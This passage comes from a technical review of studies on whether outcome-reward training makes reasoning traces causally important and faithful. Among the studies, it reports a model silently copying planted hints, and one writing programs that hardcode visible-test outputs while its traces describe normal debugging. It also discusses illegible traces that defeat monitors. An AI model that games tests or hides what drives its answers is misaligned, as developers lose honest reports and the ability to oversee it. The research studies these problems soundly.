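If the derivation is right, outcome reward should make traces matter more on some tasks and leave them unimportant on others. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, had learned to follow instructions but not to write long traces. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples per task, with eight attempts at each question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

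They measured two properties. *Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) is a finer version of early answering. The researchers cut the trace after every token k and recorded the probability p_k that the model would give its original answer. They then compared p_k with p_T, the probability after the complete trace of T tokens:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 bit if the answer's probability rises from 0 to 1. A model that gave its answer a probability of 0.8 throughout the trace and 1 at the end would have a CIR of about 0.11 bits.

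*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) tests whether the trace alone leads to a clear answer. The researchers deleted the answer wherever it appeared in the trace and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the reasoning, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which both attempts gave the same answer. A trace can score well even if it is wrong or leaves out steps.

Accuracy improved with training, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, and Yu and colleagues conclude that on these the model had in effect chosen its answer before writing the trace. CIR alone cannot fully establish this, because a long trace in which the model reaches its result early and then checks it would also score low.

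A better test is whether the model could have learned the task without a trace. They therefore repeated the training with a model that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the model trained with a trace was on average 0.053 less accurate than the one trained without. On the other tasks, it was 0.18 more accurate. Traces that the model did not use for its answer thus brought no benefit, which agrees with the derivation.

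Larger accuracy gains were more likely to involve the trace. CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the hardest problems in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But across the 40 puzzles, the change in accuracy was not significantly correlated with the change in CIR, so a large gain is at best a rough sign that a trace has become important.

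In one extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to write only "reasoning process here" before its answers to Futoshiki, a number puzzle. The phrase is the prompt's placeholder for the reasoning. The derivation can explain why the reward allowed this, but not why the model wrote so little. Shorter traces may have reduced the risk of running out of tokens, or the text may have drifted because nothing depended on it.

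### When the model has not found a useful trace

A trace that contributes nothing may mean that the task doesn't require one, or that the model hasn't learned to write a useful one. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended close to zero, including rotating matrices, counting bits and small sudokus. They first fine-tuned the model on a few traces by OpenAI's o3-mini, using only the reasoning and not the final answers, and then trained it with the outcome reward as before. The approximate results at the end of training were:

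| Example traces | CIR | SR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 | higher with more examples |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 | higher with more examples |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 | up to about 0.63 |

With enough examples, the model reached an accuracy that outcome reward alone had not. Useful traces therefore existed for these tasks, but the untrained model probably wrote them too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. This matches the row in the earlier table where the model writes a working trace 1 per cent of the time. Across all 40 tasks, those with more important or clearer traces before training also tended to have them afterwards, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

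This result limits what we can infer when a model ignores its reasoning trace. Ignoring the trace may show that this model, after this training, answers just as well without it, but a different starting point could have led to a better model that needs its trace. Part of the improvement may also come from what the examples taught the model about the puzzles, since o3-mini is much stronger than a 3-billion-parameter model.

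Yu and colleagues also found that adding either CIR or SR to the reward raised both measures but left accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The model therefore seems to have used its traces more without needing them more, since it could reach the same accuracy while relying on them less. The extra term did not reliably help on tasks where the original model almost always failed, because it rewarded a clearer path to an answer but gave no information about how to find the right one.

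### Rewards that favour a shortcut

The derivation so far treats Q(z) as fixed, but the answer term changes Q(z) during training. The model can get more reward by writing better traces or by learning to answer well regardless of what the trace contains.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* gave Gemma-3-1B such an alternative on multiplication and division problems. Each prompt included the words "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. The number was correct 75 per cent of the time, so the model could earn an average reward of 0.75 by copying it.

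Suppose that half of the model's traces are good and lead to a correct answer with probability 0.9, while the other half are bad and do so with probability 0.1, for an average reward of 0.5. If the model learns to copy the hint after every trace, its average reward rises to 0.75. But Q(z) is then 0.75 for every trace, so the gradient on the choice between good and bad traces falls from 0.2 to 0. The model would get an average reward of 0.9 if it always wrote a good trace and answered from it, but the reward no longer pushes it towards doing so.

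In the experiment, the accuracy of the model with ordinary GRPO training levelled off near 75 per cent, and it copied wrong hints more and more often. Its traces seldom mentioned the hint. The researchers then changed the hint's value, sometimes in the prompt and sometimes in the trace, and compared how much each change affected the answer:

score = (effect of changing the trace − effect of changing the prompt) / (sum of the two effects)

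The score is positive if the trace matters more to the answer and negative if the prompt does. With ordinary training, the score became increasingly negative, which shows that the answer came to depend more on the hint in the prompt than on anything in the trace. With CoT Gradient, it stayed near or above zero, and the model solved more of the problems with wrong hints. The reward was the same in both cases, so the choice of which positions could update the weights affected how much the model learned to rely on the hint.

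In a second experiment, the model repaired faulty computer programs and earned a reward if they passed a set of visible tests. It learned to write programs that listed the expected output for each test. Eventually, nearly all its programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32 per cent passed hidden ones. Its traces still described ordinary debugging and almost never mentioned the list. With CoT Gradient, the model also cheated, but it usually wrote the list in its trace first. This made the trace more informative to a reader but did not improve the program.

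These experiments show what an outcome reward can do when a shortcut is available, but not how often shortcuts arise in training, because the researchers added the hints and visible tests deliberately. The experiments were also limited to models with at most 12 billion parameters.

### When answers improve faster than traces

The same separation between trace and answer can develop without a planted shortcut. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to count objects and judge where they are. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the required format. They checked at intervals whether the conclusion in the trace matched the final answer. They call this agreement faithfulness, but it is narrower than the property defined earlier, since a trace can agree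 with the answer without describing how the model reached it.

As training progressed, accuracy rose but consistency generally declined. This also happened when the researchers added geometry problems to the training data, which they had thought might encourage more careful reasoning. They warn that repeating the same training run sometimes changed the results more than changing the training data did.

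This can happen even if the traces don't get worse. Suppose a model's traces reach the right conclusion 70 per cent of the time and its answers always agree with them. If training then teaches the model to answer correctly from the image 80 per cent of the time, without changing the traces, at least 10 per cent of its answers must contradict their traces.

The models probably had little need for a trace on these tasks. Zhao and colleagues took five existing models, all trained with reinforcement learning from the same Qwen model, and replaced their reasoning with an uninformative sentence. Accuracy fell by at most 2.25 points across models and benchmarks, and in one case rose by 6.15. A trace that began with a false statement lowered accuracy much more. The traces were therefore used but not needed, like the inserted sentence about Melbourne in the earlier example. During the researchers'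 own training, accuracy after such false beginnings also rose while consistency fell, so the model was apparently learning to give the right answer despite its trace.

Rewarding an answer only if it was correct and agreed with the trace helped keep the answer and trace consistent. But when this reward was combined with training examples that contained correct and incorrect captions or reasoning, the model learned to rely on the correct ones to earn the full reward, and did not learn to tell correct text from incorrect. A model can therefore also learn to produce a trace that agrees with its answer without reasoning as its developers intended.

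### Training on traces from the wrong maze

It is hard to tell whether every step of a reasoning trace written in natural language is valid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training transformers from scratch on mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The example traces came from A*, a standard algorithm that repeatedly explores the most promising cell. Each line of a trace records a cell that the algorithm adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes exploring, along with the distance so far and an estimate of the distance left. A program can check every line against the algorithm's rules.

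Some models were trained on correct traces and others on swapped traces, each taken from a different maze. The path at the end was correct in both cases. On mazes without loops, a model trained only on the paths solved 10.0 per cent, one trained on correct traces solved 79.9 per cent, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3 per cent.

A model that perfectly imitates swapped traces writes traces unrelated to the maze it is solving. Such a trace can't carry an intermediate result about that maze, so it works like the erasing replacements in He and colleagues' Necessity theorem. The benefit over training on paths alone must have another source, perhaps extra positions for computation or the effect of longer examples on learning. The model also writes the path one move at a time, which allows some serial computation after the trace ends.

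Mixing the two kinds of trace worked less well. Accuracy fell when a few training traces were swapped, then recovered as the proportion of swapped traces grew. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data may matter more than its meaning.

Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, rewarding them for correct paths. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had learned from. The last column gives the share of solved mazes whose whole trace was valid.

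| Mazes and traces in training | Mazes solved | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| No loops, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random walls, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |

The reward never made swapped traces valid, though all of these models got better at finding paths. On mazes with random walls, nearly half of the valid traces also disappeared under the reward. This is what we would expect from the derivation if an invalid trace is as likely as a valid one to end in a correct path.

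A small change in the wording of the traces could produce the fall from 81 to 43 per cent, because one mistake makes a whole trace invalid. If a trace has 500 operations and 1 in 2,500 is wrong, about 82 per cent of traces are fully valid. If 1 in 625 is wrong, only 45 per cent are. Drift in text that doesn't affect the reward could raise the error rate by this much.

A model may still use an invalid trace. During reinforcement learning, it might have started to encode something about the maze in operations that break the rules of A*. The share of valid traces doesn't measure this, and only changing the traces could show whether the path depends on them. The models were also small, with about 380 million parameters, and were trained only on mazes, but an additional experiment with the pretrained Qwen3-8B gave broadly similar results.

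Even the length of a trace depended more on the training data than on the problem's difficulty. For the model trained on mazes without loops, the rank correlation between trace length and difficulty was 0.98 on mazes of the same kind, but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. A long trace is therefore not good evidence that a model is doing more work on a harder problem.

### Traces that work and traces that people can read

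Outcome reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is readable. If a model needs to pass on an intermediate result, the reward favours any text from which the model can recover that result, whether it writes "the product is 320" or uses a private code. If both versions lead to a correct answer 90 per cent of the time, the reward favours neither, and the model will usually keep to ordinary language because it learned to write that first. If the code leads to slightly fewer mistakes, or if training also penalises length and the code is shorter, training pushes the model towards the code.

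*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning traces, then gave coherent answers. Claude models' traces were more legible. Illegible text could be shorthand that the model uses, or it could be text the model doesn't use, which drifted because the reward didn't depend on it. Someone monitoring the model would need to respond differently in each case, but can't tell which it is just by reading the trace.

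Needing the trace also does not push a model to disclose everything that influenced it. The trace has to contain what the answer requires, which may not include the reason the model chose one approach over another. Chen and colleagues found that acknowledgement of hints levelled off early in outcome-based training, and it declined in the mathematics experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. That paper also compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 per cent of its traces and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54.3 per cent, yet removing the trace changed Qwen's answers less. The paper treats this as a fault in the removal test, but the test may have measured dependence correctly, because a model can mention a hint without depending on its trace.

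Reward can also teach a model to stop using a trace it once needed. In the example with traces A and B, suppose further training raises the chance of a correct answer after B from 0.1 to 0.85, because the model learns to solve the problem in its layers. The gradient between the two traces then falls from 0.2 to 0.0125. Baherwani and colleagues saw a related change when reinforcement learning with filler made a model better at multiplying in a single pass.

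When the answer stops depending on the trace in this way, the trace may still look different from the text the model first imitated, because it can keep detailed calculations, checks or abbreviations from earlier training. So a trace that training has changed heavily is evidence that the text mattered at some point in training, or that something like a length penalty acted on it, but not that the model still uses it.

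A model cannot learn to solve a task without its trace if the task needs more serial computation than one forward pass can perform. On long lists from A5, improving the answer term cannot raise accuracy above 1/60 unless the answer depends on the trace. As long as some of the model's traces work and others fail, the reward keeps making the ones that work more likely. On school arithmetic, visual judgements and many short puzzles, a larger or better-trained model may be able to do the same computation before it writes anything.
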